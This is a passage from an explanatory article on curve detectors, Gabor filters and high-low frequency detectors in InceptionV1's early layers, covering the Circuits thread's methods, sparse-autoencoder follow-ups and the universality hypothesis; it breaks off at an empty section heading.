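# Curve detectors and other early vision features that recur across image classifiers

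## Early layers of an image classifier, and what it means for a feature to recur

Curve detectors are units inside image-recognition networks that each respond to curved lines and boundaries of one orientation. The best-studied ones are in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a neural network that Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into a thousand categories. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by adjusting nearly seven million weights (the variable numbers inside the network) so that its answers agreed with the labels. The curve detectors formed during this training even though the labels were for things like Siberian huskies and none were for curves.

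Between 2020 and 2021, a group of researchers, several of them at OpenAI, studied InceptionV1 neuron by neuron in the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. They also noticed that some of its early features appear in networks with different designs that other people had trained separately. In the opening article, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality, the hypothesis that analogous features and analogous connections between them form in different models trained on different tasks. They called the claim speculative and their own evidence for it "anecdotal".

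### Convolution, ReLU and the neuron

A picture enters InceptionV1 as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers (red, green and blue) at each pixel. A convolutional layer turns one such grid of numbers into another. It does so with filters, each of which is a small block of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the grid, multiplies each weight by the number underneath it, and adds up the products together with a constant. Then it shifts the filter along and does the same again:

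$$z(x,y) = b + \sum_{i,j,c} w(i,j,c)\, a(x+i,\,y+j,\,c)$$

Here $a$ is the incoming grid, $c$ runs over its channels (red, green and blue for the picture), $i$ and $j$ run over the positions within the filter, $w$ stands for the filter's weights and $b$ for the constant. After every convolution, InceptionV1 applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero: $h = \max(0, z)$. Without the ReLU, any stack of convolutions would amount to one weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing.

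Each filter yields one output grid, or channel. Since the same weights apply at every position, the Circuits papers treat the whole channel as a single neuron, which computes one function all over the image. A neuron's incoming weights therefore form a block with the width and height of the filter and a depth equal to the number of incoming channels (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021, *Visualizing Weights*). A neuron with a 3×3 filter and 64 incoming channels has 576 weights. In the first layer, one can display the weights as a small colour picture. Later layers have too many incoming channels for that, and their weights mean little until one knows what the earlier neurons respond to.

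### The first five layers of InceptionV1

Most of what follows concerns the network's first five layers. The widths, filter sizes and grids below follow the design in *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), and the layer names come from the Circuits thread.

| Layer | Neurons | Filters | Output grid | Some features found there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 | 112×112 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
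| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 | 56×56 | edges, whatever their exact position |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 | 56×56 | lines, tiny curves, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 side by side | 28×28 | high-low frequency detectors, small circles |
| mixed3b | 480 | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 side by side | 28×28 | curve detectors, object boundaries |

That makes 1,056 neurons. The grids shrink because the first filter moves two pixels at a time and because pooling steps between the layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The two "mixed" layers are Inception modules, which gave the network its name. In each module, filters of several sizes and a pooling branch work in parallel on the same input, and the module joins their outputs into one stack of channels. A 1×1 convolution before the larger filters reduces the number of channels to save computation. The Circuits papers count a module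 as one layer, while Szegedy and colleagues count it as two, which gives the whole network 22 layers.

### Three families of features

A feature is a property of the input that a neuron responds to. Sometimes detecting a feature requires a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Early features often come in families, each made up of the same pattern in different orientations or colours.

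The oldest of the three families here, and the least disputed, is the Gabor filter: a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges. The textbook chapter *Filter Banks* constructs it by multiplying a wave by a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. In its sine form,

$$g(x,y) = A\,\sin(u_0x+v_0y)\;e^{-(x^2+y^2)/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the patch in pixels, and $\sigma$ sets how far the patch extends before it fades. The numbers $u_0$ and $v_0$ give the speed of the wave's rise and fall in the two directions, in radians per pixel. Between them they fix the orientation of the stripes and also their spacing, which is $2\pi/\sqrt{u_0^2+v_0^2}$ pixels from one light stripe to the next. The constant $A$ only scales the result; the textbook sets it to $1/(2\pi\sigma^2)$. With a cosine in place of the sine, a light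 stripe sits in the middle and the filter suits thin lines; the sine form is light on one side and dark on the other, and suits edges.

Setting $\sigma = 2$, $u_0 = \pi/4$ and $v_0 = 0$ gives upright stripes eight pixels apart. With $A = 1$, the weights along the middle row from $x=-3$ to $x=3$ are −0.23, −0.61, −0.62, 0, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.23. If this row lies across an edge with dark pixels (value 0) on the left and bright pixels (value 1) on the right, the weighted sum is 1.46. On an evenly bright patch, the weights cancel and the sum is 0. If the edge runs from bright to dark, the sum is −1.46, which ReLU turns into 0. A single Gabor filter therefore misses every edge of the opposite polarity, and trained networks usually contain a partner filter with all the signs reversed.

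*Filter Banks* also points out that Gabor filters closely resemble the response patterns of some cells in the visual cortex of mammals. This resemblance was known long before the Circuits thread, and it is one reason researchers became interested in whether features in later layers recur too.

Curve detectors are the second family. InceptionV1 has curve-sensitive neurons in four successive layers, and the Circuits papers examine ten of them, in mixed3b, most closely. Each of the ten responds most strongly to curves of one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels, but it also responds to a wide range of other radii and is largely unaffected by colour and brightness. Together they cover most orientations, with a few gaps that other neurons help to fill.

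Fewer people would have predicted the third feature, the high-low frequency detector. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side of their field and smooth or coarse texture on the other. "Frequency" here means how rapidly light and dark alternate across the image. The neurons respond strongly to the feathers on a hummingbird's head against a blurred background, and also to a watermark's lettering. They therefore don't detect only object boundaries, although later layers use them for that purpose. Like the curve detectors, they build on simpler features from the layers below.

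### How researchers tell what a neuron detects

All of these descriptions are interpretations, and the case for recurrence is only as good as the methods behind them.

One method, feature visualization, starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the neuron's activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, published such images for every channel of InceptionV1. For a curve detector, the method reliably produces images of curves, even when the program also rewards variety among them. Whatever appears in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the evidence is causal and not only correlational. But the method shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, and the neuron might respond to something quite different at moderate levels, which make up nearly all of its activity. Borowski and colleagues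 (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations*, found that ordinary photographs that excite the neuron help people predict its activity better than the synthetic images do.

Those photographs are called dataset examples. Researchers run the training images through the network and look at those that strongly excite the neuron, and ideally also at those that weakly excite or inhibit it. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) did this for neuron 379 in mixed3b, which fires in only 11% of cases. Many of its strongest images show clocks. The photographs alone could not distinguish a clock detector from a curve detector, so the researchers traced which earlier neurons had driven the response and visualized them, which revealed the curve rather than the clock. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand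 without seeing the activations. Weighted by how much each level of activation adds to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images after finding faint curves in many of the images Cammarata had marked as unrelated, though they relied largely on their own visual judgement.

To remove some of the guesswork, the researchers drew curves of known radius and orientation. Some of these drawings drove curve detectors up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on photographs. Drawings of sharp angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the corner became rounder. Barely visible changes to a drawing could also shift the response by several standard deviations, so these neurons are far from perfect measures of curvature.

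A tuning curve, a standard tool of neuroscience, plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus. Rotating an image that excites one curve detector lowers that detector's response and raises the response of the detector tuned to the neighbouring orientation. This is the main evidence that the ten neurons form a family. The corresponding test for high-low frequency detectors varies both the orientation of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies.

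### Four things that may recur

If researchers use these tools to find curve detectors in a second network, they may have shown any of several things, some of which are much harder to establish than others.

In the least demanding sense, a feature recurs if a second network has a feature that fits the same description. Someone looks at visualizations and tuning curves from both networks and judges that "curve detector" fits each. Olah and colleagues were wary of relying on this judgment alone, or on a correlation between neurons. They observed that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would fire on many of the same photographs but be importantly different features.

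A linear match concerns whole layers and needs no descriptions at all. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give exact definitions of this and of the stricter neuron match, under the names weak and strong alignment. Write $z^A(s)$ for the list of values that a layer of network A computes for a picture $s$, before ReLU, and $z^B(s)$ for the same in network B. The layers match linearly if one fixed matrix $T$ and one fixed offset $a$ satisfy

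$$z^B(s) = T\,z^A(s) + a \quad\text{for every picture } s,$$

where the map must not merge distinct values. The two layers then carry the same information in the same space, but they may divide it among their neurons in different ways. Say that network A has one neuron for upright edges and one for level edges, while in network B one neuron computes the sum of those two values and another their difference. A picture that gives 3 and 1 in A gives 4 and 2 in B, and half the sum and half the difference of B's values recover A's exactly. The linear match is perfect, and yet B has no neuron for upright edges.

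For a neuron match, every neuron $j$ in A must have its own partner in B, whose value is that of $j$ multiplied by some non-zero number. Only the order and scale of the neurons may differ. The networks in the example fail this test, which matters because of ReLU. For a picture that gives 1 and 3, network A passes on both numbers. Network B computes 4 and −2, but ReLU changes the −2 to 0, so the two original values can't be recovered in the next layer. Real networks almost never match exactly in either sense, so researchers report how closely they match. One measure that Yamins and Nayebi use for the neuron match is the share of A's neurons that have a partner in B.

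A circuit, as Olah and colleagues define it, is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats circuits as the leading way to model a network's internal mechanism, though not the only one. Olah and colleagues wrote that showing that a circuit recurs would require finding the analogous features in several layers of several models, then showing that the same pattern of weights links them in each model. Matching neurons in a single layer cannot establish this. For example, a high-low frequency detector could arise from unoriented texture detectors placed side by side or from earlier detectors that already have an orientation, and its responses might look much the same either way. A circuit can also recur without whole layers matching, since two networks could wire up their curve detectors identically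 and have little else in common.

### Why the distinction matters

The Circuits papers explain how InceptionV1 computes features from particular earlier features and weights, though they acknowledge that the curve circuit contains many smaller weights whose role is not understood. A network may have more than one such explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every sub-network, which nobody can do for InceptionV1. Many sub-networks reproduced the full network's behaviour without error, and a single sub-network could often be interpreted as several incompatible sequences of logical steps.

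If the evidence from inside one network fits several explanations of a circuit, the recurrence of features in other networks might help decide between them, depending on what exactly recurs and why. Finding curve detectors in a second network supports one account of InceptionV1's wiring over another only if that finding was less likely under the other account.

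## How InceptionV1 detects curves and changes of texture, according to the Circuits authors

The Circuits authors explained two of InceptionV1's early circuits in enough detail that results from other networks can support or contradict their explanation. According to them, curve detectors are built in stages from detectors for edges, then lines and very short curves, while high-low frequency detectors are built from texture detectors that have no preferred orientation. They based both explanations on the trained network's weights, but they tested the curve circuit much more extensively than the high-low frequency circuit.

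### From edges to short curves

Curve detection in InceptionV1 starts with the Gabor filters of conv2d0, which are messier than those of most other classifiers. The Circuits authors guess that too little of the training signal reached this first layer, because the network predates some techniques that later made deep networks easier to train. The filters still come in pairs with opposite signs, as cleaner Gabor filters do, and the next layer uses both members of a pair.

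The filters of conv2d1 are only 1×1, so a single weight links each incoming neuron to each outgoing one. Some neurons in this layer, which the authors call complex Gabors, have positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including filters of opposite sign. If one filter computes $z$ at some position, its partner computes $-z$. ReLU turns whichever is negative into zero, and with weights of 1 the sum of the two is

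$$\max(0,z) + \max(0,-z) = |z|.$$

The example filter with stripes eight pixels apart gave 1.46 for an edge from dark to bright and −1.46 for the reverse. A complex Gabor built from that filter and its partner gives 1.46 for both, so its output doesn't depend on which side is bright. Pooling, together with filters whose stripes sit at slightly different offsets, also makes the output fairly insensitive to the edge's exact position. In this pattern, which the Circuits authors call "union over cases", several neurons detect separate versions of a thing, and one neuron in the next layer responds to any of them.

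Shape detectors first appear in conv2d2, where the 3×3 filters can combine edges at neighbouring positions. A row of edges with the same orientation makes a line, and about a quarter of the layer's 192 neurons respond more strongly to a single long line than to a striped patch. A neuron detects a tiny curve if the orientation it responds to most turns slightly from one position to the next. Many of these tiny-curve neurons respond best to several nested curves of increasing radius, and the authors believe this is why later curve detectors tolerate different radii. None of the shape neurons in this layer is strictly selective. A line detector, for example, still responds moderately to a small curve that touches the line.

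Detectors for a single curve form in mixed3a. These "early curves" already resemble the finished detectors in mixed3b, except that a neuron that responds to an arch (∩) also responds weakly to a cup (∪), the same curve turned by 180 degrees. The authors call this second response an echo. Echoes appear in conv2d2 and mixed3a but not in the ten curve neurons of mixed3b.

### Tangent curves

For the last step, from mixed3a to mixed3b, Olah and colleagues displayed the weights. A 5×5 block of weights connects each early curve detector to each of the ten later ones. If both detectors prefer the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along a curve of that orientation, with small negative or zero weights around it. A long curve touches a shorter curve of similar orientation at every point, and the later neuron adds up the evidence for these "tangent curves" along the long curve. Early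 detectors for the opposite orientation connect to the later neuron with negative weights at the same points.

Two details fit this reading. When the early detector's orientation is slightly off, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that it matches better. The whole arrangement of weights also rotates with the orientation that each mixed3b neuron prefers. The Circuits authors call this equivariance, meaning that neurons in a family share one design and differ only in rotation.

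A small invented example shows how the sum behaves. Suppose a neuron for arches takes input from early arch detectors through $W$ and from early cup detectors through $-\tfrac12 W$, where

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&1&1&0\\ 1&0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose also that an early detector outputs 1 for its own curve, 0.4 for a straight line and 0.3 (the echo) for the opposed curve. The arch in the table covers all five non-zero cells of $W$, while the line and the cup cover only the three in the second row.

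| Drawing | Input from arch detectors | Input from cup detectors | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 5 × 1 = 5 | −½ × 5 × 0.3 = −0.75 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Straight line | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | −½ × 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cup | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | −½ × 3 × 1 = −1.5 | −0.6 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the cup would still produce 0.9. So inhibition from the opposite orientation is enough to remove the echo, at least in this toy version.

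The real circuit is less tidy in two ways. First, mixed3a and mixed3b don't connect directly. In the design by Szegedy and colleagues, a 1×1 convolution compresses the 256 channels of mixed3a into 32, and the 5×5 filters work on those. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together to get a single block for each pair of neurons:

$$W(i,j,c) = \sum_{r=1}^{32} V(i,j,r)\,U(r,c),$$

where $U$ holds the 1×1 weights and $V$ the 5×5 weights. This leaves out the ReLU that follows the 1×1 convolution, as they acknowledge. The omission can mislead. Imagine two early neurons, A and B, which feed one of the 32 channels with weights of 1 and −2, and suppose that channel feeds the curve neuron with a weight of −1. Multiplied out, B's weight is $(-2)\times(-1) = +2$, so B appears to excite the curve neuron. In the network itself, the channel passes on $\max(0, A-2B)$. If A is silent, that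 is zero whatever B does, and B has no effect at all. It matters only while A is active, when it reduces the inhibition that A causes. The pictures of weights are therefore a guide to the network's computation and fall short of an exact account of it.

The second complication is that a single curve neuron has 5 × 5 × 256 = 6,400 weights. The strongest come from early curve and line features, and many smaller ones come from other features. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that a second kind of stimulus would make the neurons fire, but many of the small weights remain unexplained, and weights that are negligible individually could still matter together.

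*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) removed weights from AlexNet, an older image classifier, and compared how a neuron that appears to detect concentric circles responded to 90-degree arcs of various sizes and rotations before and after. The results suggested that arcs at different rotations depend on separate sets of weights, whereas arcs of different sizes at the same rotation share a set. A similar test on InceptionV1 could show whether the weights along the curve produce the curve response by themselves.

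### What the circuit predicts about neuron 379

According to the tangent-curve account, curves of the right orientation should excite a curve neuron, straight lines should leave it near its threshold, and opposed curves should push it far below the threshold. The Circuits authors could check this order in their records of neuron 379 in mixed3b, without looking at the weights.

The researchers recorded a curve detector's value before ReLU so that they could also see inhibition. On photographs, the average is about −200, so the neuron rarely fires. Above zero, the frequency of activations falls exponentially with their strength, which makes strong ones very rare. The researchers then sampled images from the whole range and found the order that the circuit predicts. Images with the highest values contained curves like the one in the neuron's synthetic image, and weakly positive ones contained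 curves that were too flat, tilted or broken. Images with values around zero mostly contained straight lines or no arcs, though some had curves about 45 degrees off. Curves rotated further than that produced the most negative values.

Cammarata quantified the first part of this by sorting images by hand. The sample contained the same number of images from each 100-unit band of activation, so that rare strong activations were as well represented as common weak ones. Cammarata gave each image one of four labels. "Curve" meant a curve that ran across most of the picture and had a similar orientation to the one in the neuron's synthetic image. An "imperfect curve" had at least one serious defect, an "opposing curve" was more than 45 degrees off, and an "unrelated" image had no curve.

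The labels separated well by activation. But nearly all of the neuron's activity is weak, and many weakly activating images carried the label "unrelated". How much this matters depends on how one weights the cases. To arrive at 55% for curves and imperfect curves, the authors weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output. If $p(a)$ is the frequency of activation $a$, and $q(a)$ is the share of images at that level with a curve or an imperfect curve, then the two labels together account for

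$$\frac{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,q(a)\,da}{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,da}$$

of the expected activation. To see what the weighting does, suppose a neuron gives 500 in one case out of a thousand and 10 in one case out of ten. The strong responses make up about 1% of its firing but a third of its average output. The authors regarded the measure as conservative, since later steps such as max pooling favour high values even more.

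A figure of 55% means the other 45% could be something else. The tools that revealed faint curves in many of the "unrelated" pictures multiplied the activity in mixed3a by the weights into the neuron. They used the same multiplied-out weights and left out the same ReLU, so the faint curves are at best partly independent evidence.

Drawings gave a cleaner test because the researchers controlled every property of the stimulus. They measured the neuron's response to each combination of radius and orientation. Tight curves excited the neuron over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones did, which makes sense because a tighter curve turns through more orientations within the neuron's field, and a full circle contains all of them. Straight edges, which can be regarded as curves of infinite radius, excited the neuron partially and only within a narrow band of orientations. Angles produced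 two such bands, one for each arm. In each band, one arm lay along the tangent of the preferred curve, and the response peaked where the bands met. A neuron that sums tangent pieces along a curve should respond this way.

The maps also contained fine wisps, which reflect the neuron's sensitivity to barely visible changes in a drawing. This sensitivity is unexpected under this account, because a sum over many tangent curves should change gradually. The authors saw the same sensitivity as early as the Gabor family in conv2d1, so the later curve neurons may inherit it. They also suspected that an attacker who could alter individual pixels, rather than only two properties of a drawing, would find much larger effects.

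A plot of the ten neurons' combined responses across orientations has two large gaps among curves facing one way and smaller gaps among curves facing the opposite way. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves of two quite different orientations, help fill these gaps.

### A curve detector written by hand

A person who understands how a circuit works should be able to build one, and the Circuits authors tested their account of the curve neurons this way. The slides for Olah's (2020) talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a "clean room" version of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. A short Python program set the weights according to the authors' understanding of the algorithm, without any training.

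Rohin Shah, who summarized the work for the Alignment Newsletter, reported that one of the authors chose these weights without looking at the original network's. The hand-built network has around 50,000 parameters, under 1% of InceptionV1's total but far too many to set one at a time. Repetition across orientations made the job manageable. Shah wrote that this repetition, called equivariance, reduces the amount a person has to understand by a factor of about 50, which would leave roughly a thousand numbers. Gabor filters combine into rough lines, and these into lines and early curves, which together form the final curves. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights from the simpler shapes that lie along the tangent of its own shape.

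In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the imitation by showing the same drawings to the handmade curve neurons and the originals. They found that the handmade neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues had earlier written that the handmade weights "significantly mimic" the originals. According to Shah, however, the handmade detectors are not robust to colours and textures, whereas the originals are largely unaffected by colour and brightness.

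This is strong evidence that the algorithm suffices to detect curves in simple drawings. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 detects them in this way, because two networks can respond alike and still differ in their wiring. The handmade network also lacks whatever makes InceptionV1's curve neurons tolerant of colour and texture, which must lie in weights outside the simple account of lines and curves. Cammarata studied how the shape neurons use increasingly sophisticated texture and colour neurons from layer to layer. Some of the small, unexplained weights may well belong to this part of the circuit.

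Editing the original network's weights is a more direct test of what the network relies on. Olah's slides describe a circuit for animal heads in which removing a detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right.

### Two ways to build a high-low frequency detector

Most people could guess roughly how to detect curves before seeing any weights. For the fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a, there are at least two reasonable guesses about where their orientation comes from, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes both.

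Under the first hypothesis, some neurons in conv2d2 respond to fine texture and others to coarse or smooth texture, regardless of its orientation. A texture-change detector in mixed3a gets its orientation by taking input from fine-texture neurons on one side of its field and coarse-texture neurons on the other. The authors call this the invariant-to-equivariant hypothesis, because neurons that respond the same way at any orientation feed a family of detectors, each with its own orientation.

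The second hypothesis, called equivariant-to-equivariant, is that conv2d2 already contains small, oriented detectors of changes in texture. A detector in mixed3a would then combine several of these along a line, much as the curve neurons combine early curves.

The two constructions would produce different weights. Under the first, the earlier neurons should fall into two groups, one with positive weights on one side of the filter and negative weights on the other, and one with the reverse. Under the second, an earlier neuron with the matching orientation should have a stripe of positive weights down the middle of the filter, where the dividing line lies. The authors found the two groups for neuron 110 of mixed3a and for the other detectors, with the pattern turned to suit each orientation. They were more surprised that all the detectors draw on the same two groups, one of which seems to respond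 to fine textures in general and the other to coarse ones.

To check that these groups were more than an impression, the authors used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by a product of smaller ones. For detector $n$, filter position $(i,j)$ and conv2d2 neuron $c$, the approximation is

$$W_n(i,j,c) \approx S_{n}^{\mathrm{HF}}(i,j)\,C^{\mathrm{HF}}(c) + S_{n}^{\mathrm{LF}}(i,j)\,C^{\mathrm{LF}}(c).$$

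All the detectors share $C^{\mathrm{HF}}$ and $C^{\mathrm{LF}}$, two lists of non-negative numbers that specify how much each conv2d2 neuron belongs to the high-frequency factor and to the low-frequency factor. Each detector has its own maps $S$, which may contain negative numbers. A detector with a 3×3 filter over 192 incoming neurons has 1,728 multiplied-out weights, but once the shared lists are fixed, two 3×3 maps (eighteen numbers) describe it.

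The maps turned out to be nearly mirror images: where one factor excites the detector, the other inhibits it. Their columns also have a weighting of roughly 1, 2, 1, which reminded the authors of the Sobel filter, a classic edge detector from image processing. In idealized form, a detector for fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right has

$$S^{\mathrm{HF}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&-1\\ 2&0&-2\\ 1&0&-1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{\mathrm{LF}} = -S^{\mathrm{HF}}.$$

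The detector responds to a change in texture much as a simple edge filter responds to a change in brightness. If the high-frequency factor gives 1 on fine texture and 0 on coarse, and the low-frequency factor does the opposite, then a picture with fine texture on the left and coarse on the right gets 4 from each factor, for a sum of 8. The reverse arrangement gives −8, which ReLU turns into 0. On uniform texture, the positive and negative columns of weights cancel.

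To test whether the factors respond to frequency itself or only to particular fine or coarse patterns, the Circuits authors measured each factor's response to single-frequency images at different rotations. Rotation had little effect on either factor's response. Averaged over all rotations, the high-frequency factor responded to fine patterns and the low-frequency factor to coarse ones. Bright greens and magentas also slightly activate the high-frequency factor, so the separation isn't perfectly clean.

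Overall, the weights favour the first construction. The authors acknowledged two weaknesses in the evidence. First, a 1×1 convolution sits between conv2d2 and the 3×3 filters of mixed3a, as in the curve circuit. It squeezes many channels into fewer, a structure very like the factorization, which may partly explain why the two factors came out so clearly. However, the same two factors appear in networks without such a bottleneck. The second weakness affects only a further analysis, which traced the factors back to conv2d1 by removing the nonlinear steps in between. The authors called the result "not a great approximation of the model's behavior", though still useful for intuition.

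Neuron 181 of conv2d2 could have been evidence against the authors' account. It detects a contrast in texture and already has a spatial structure, so it is the kind of input the second construction needs. Under that construction, its weights to a high-low frequency detector of matching orientation should form a solid positive stripe down the middle. Instead, its weights to neuron 70 of mixed3a look like those of an ordinary fine-texture neuron, with perhaps a slight positive bias overall. The authors suggest that it responds more strongly to high frequencies and contributes in that way. This doesn't quite fit a pure version of the first construction, which would have no oriented neuron among its inputs, but it doesn't support the second either.

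The explanation for changes of texture has been tested less than the one for curves. The authors supported it with synthetic images, dataset examples, tuning curves and the factorization, but they built a handmade network only for curves.

### From texture changes to object boundaries

A feature's purpose is easier to judge from the neurons it feeds. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ranks mixed3b neurons by the overall size of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. Other neurons that use these detectors respond to bumps, curve-like shapes, or one texture surrounded by another.

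Neuron 345 of mixed3b, for example, responds to upright boundaries between objects. It gets positive weights from edges, colour contrasts, the ends of lines and changes of texture, arranged along a vertical line. A blurred background behind a sharply focused object is another sign of a boundary. Detectors for fine texture on either side of the boundary excite the neuron. This is another union over cases, like the one three layers earlier, where the network first stops distinguishing dark-to-bright edges from bright-to-dark ones. Three other boundary neurons that the authors examined have similar weights.

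High-low frequency detectors can also inhibit other neurons. Neuron 314, which responds to double boundaries, has strong negative weights from detectors of certain orientations in some places. A change of texture there would suggest a boundary where the object should continue, so it reduces the neuron's activation.

Boundary neurons are prominent among the neurons that use this feature, making up eight of the 20 in the ranking. The other twelve strongly connected neurons have some other role. The ranking is based on the size of weights, however, and a large weight from a neuron that seldom fires may have little effect.

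### Curve detectors between the neurons

The ten curve neurons leave gaps between the orientations they cover, and double curve neurons help to fill them. Each double curve neuron responds to curves in two quite different orientations, which is odd. Superposition may explain this. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, so inspecting neurons one at a time does not reveal the feature.

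Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. If $x$ is the list of activations at one position of an image, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across neurons, and $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalizes errors in the approximation and also the total size of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image, with a preference for positions of high activity, and trained on five billion samples in all. For mixed3b, the autoencoder covered only the branch with 5×5 filters, where the curve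 neurons are concentrated. It had eight times as many features as the branch has neurons.

Gorton then tested the learned features with the kind of drawings the Circuits authors had used. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to curves at orientations where no neuron did. These others are the missing detectors of the paper's title, and they fill several of the gaps in orientation.

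The autoencoder also split neuron 359, one of the double curve neurons. The three features with the largest weights to it were one for each of the two curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. The double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger, which is consistent with that suspicion. But the penalty is a setting of the autoencoder, so a change in the autoencoder's output can't by itself establish which description is true of the network. Neuron 376, a boundary detector that draws on the high-low frequency detectors, responds most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

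Gorton presents this as an early report based on examples, not a systematic survey. The original training used a single branch, on the assumption that each feature stayed within one branch. A later appendix corrects that assumption, because when Gorton trained an autoencoder on the whole of mixed3b, many features were spread across branches. No feature lay entirely in the 5×5 branch, though some had around 80% of their positive weight there, and curve detectors were disproportionately common among the features most concentrated in that branch. The original search would therefore have missed features that span several branches, but the features it found remain valid.

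These findings amend the neuron-level explanation more than they refute it. The weights between early curves and the ten neurons are unchanged, and so is their arrangement along the curve. But the list of ten is incomplete. If neuron 359 serves two features, its incoming weights should be a mixture of two curve circuits, and it would be a mistake to read them as one. Gorton measured the new detectors' responses but did not trace the weights that produce them. Expecting the same tangent-curve wiring at another rotation is natural, but it is an extrapolation from the ten neurons.

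More recently, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), whose many authors include Cammarata, questions whether separate detectors are the right units. It argues that curve neurons and autoencoder features are both slices of one continuous family. A sparse autoencoder must represent everything by single directions, so when a property varies smoothly, as orientation does, it needs a separate direction for each small range. Fel and colleagues instead trained a model whose units are blocks of several directions, so that one unit can represent both the presence of a curve and its orientation. A single block responded to curves of all orientations.

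They then measured how the block's contribution to the layer's activity changes as a drawn curve rotates through an angle $\theta$. Since a full turn brings the curve back to where it began, the contribution $m(\theta)$ traces a closed loop, and one can write it as a sum of waves:

$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega=1}^{\infty} \left(a_\omega \cos\omega\theta + b_\omega \sin\omega\theta\right),$$

with a pair of fixed directions $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ for each $\omega$. The wave that repeats once per turn accounted for 59% of the variance, the one that repeats twice for 18%, and the one that repeats three times for 12%. The faster waves permit sharper tuning. A response that follows $\cos\theta$ falls to half its peak 60 degrees away from the preferred orientation, while an equal mixture of $\cos\theta$, $\cos 2\theta$ and $\cos 3\theta$ does so after about 28 degrees. The second wave is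 also the same for an arch and a cup, and Fel and colleagues use it to explain why some curve neurons respond alike to curves half a turn apart.

The first three waves account for 89% of the variance, which Fel and colleagues report is far from what a random baseline gives. This concentration is more informative than the decomposition itself, since any closed loop can be written as a sum of such waves. Fel and colleagues call the large number of separate curve features an artifact of the method that finds them.

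The number of curve detectors in mixed3b therefore depends on whether we count neurons (ten), autoencoder features (more than ten), or blocks (one). This affects comparisons with other networks, since another network might divide the same smooth family at different orientations and have no exact match for neuron 379. The division into neurons also affects the computation. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so what the next layer receives depends on which orientations the ten neurons are tuned to.

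## The view that these features recur because they are natural for vision

Olah and colleagues noticed that other networks have curve detectors like those in InceptionV1. Universality is only the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, but they also suggest a reason. Curves, and borders between sharp and blurred regions, are so useful for recognizing objects that a system which learns to see well will probably come to detect them. Olah and colleagues called high-low frequency detectors, which respond to such borders, "a natural, useful visual feature that we didn't anticipate in advance".

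The claim that a feature is natural needs evidence other than its recurrence. Otherwise, its being natural can't explain why it recurs. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* comes close to this circular argument. It describes the feature as unexpected, reports finding it in several networks, and then suggests that perhaps it "isn't so unnatural after all". Separately from recurrence, the paper mentions that photographers have a word, bokeh, for the look of an out-of-focus background, and that blur can help viewers judge depth in virtual reality. The lens of a camera or an eye brings only a limited range of distances into focus, so a sudden change from fine texture to smoothness often marks the edge of an object.

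### The claim at full strength

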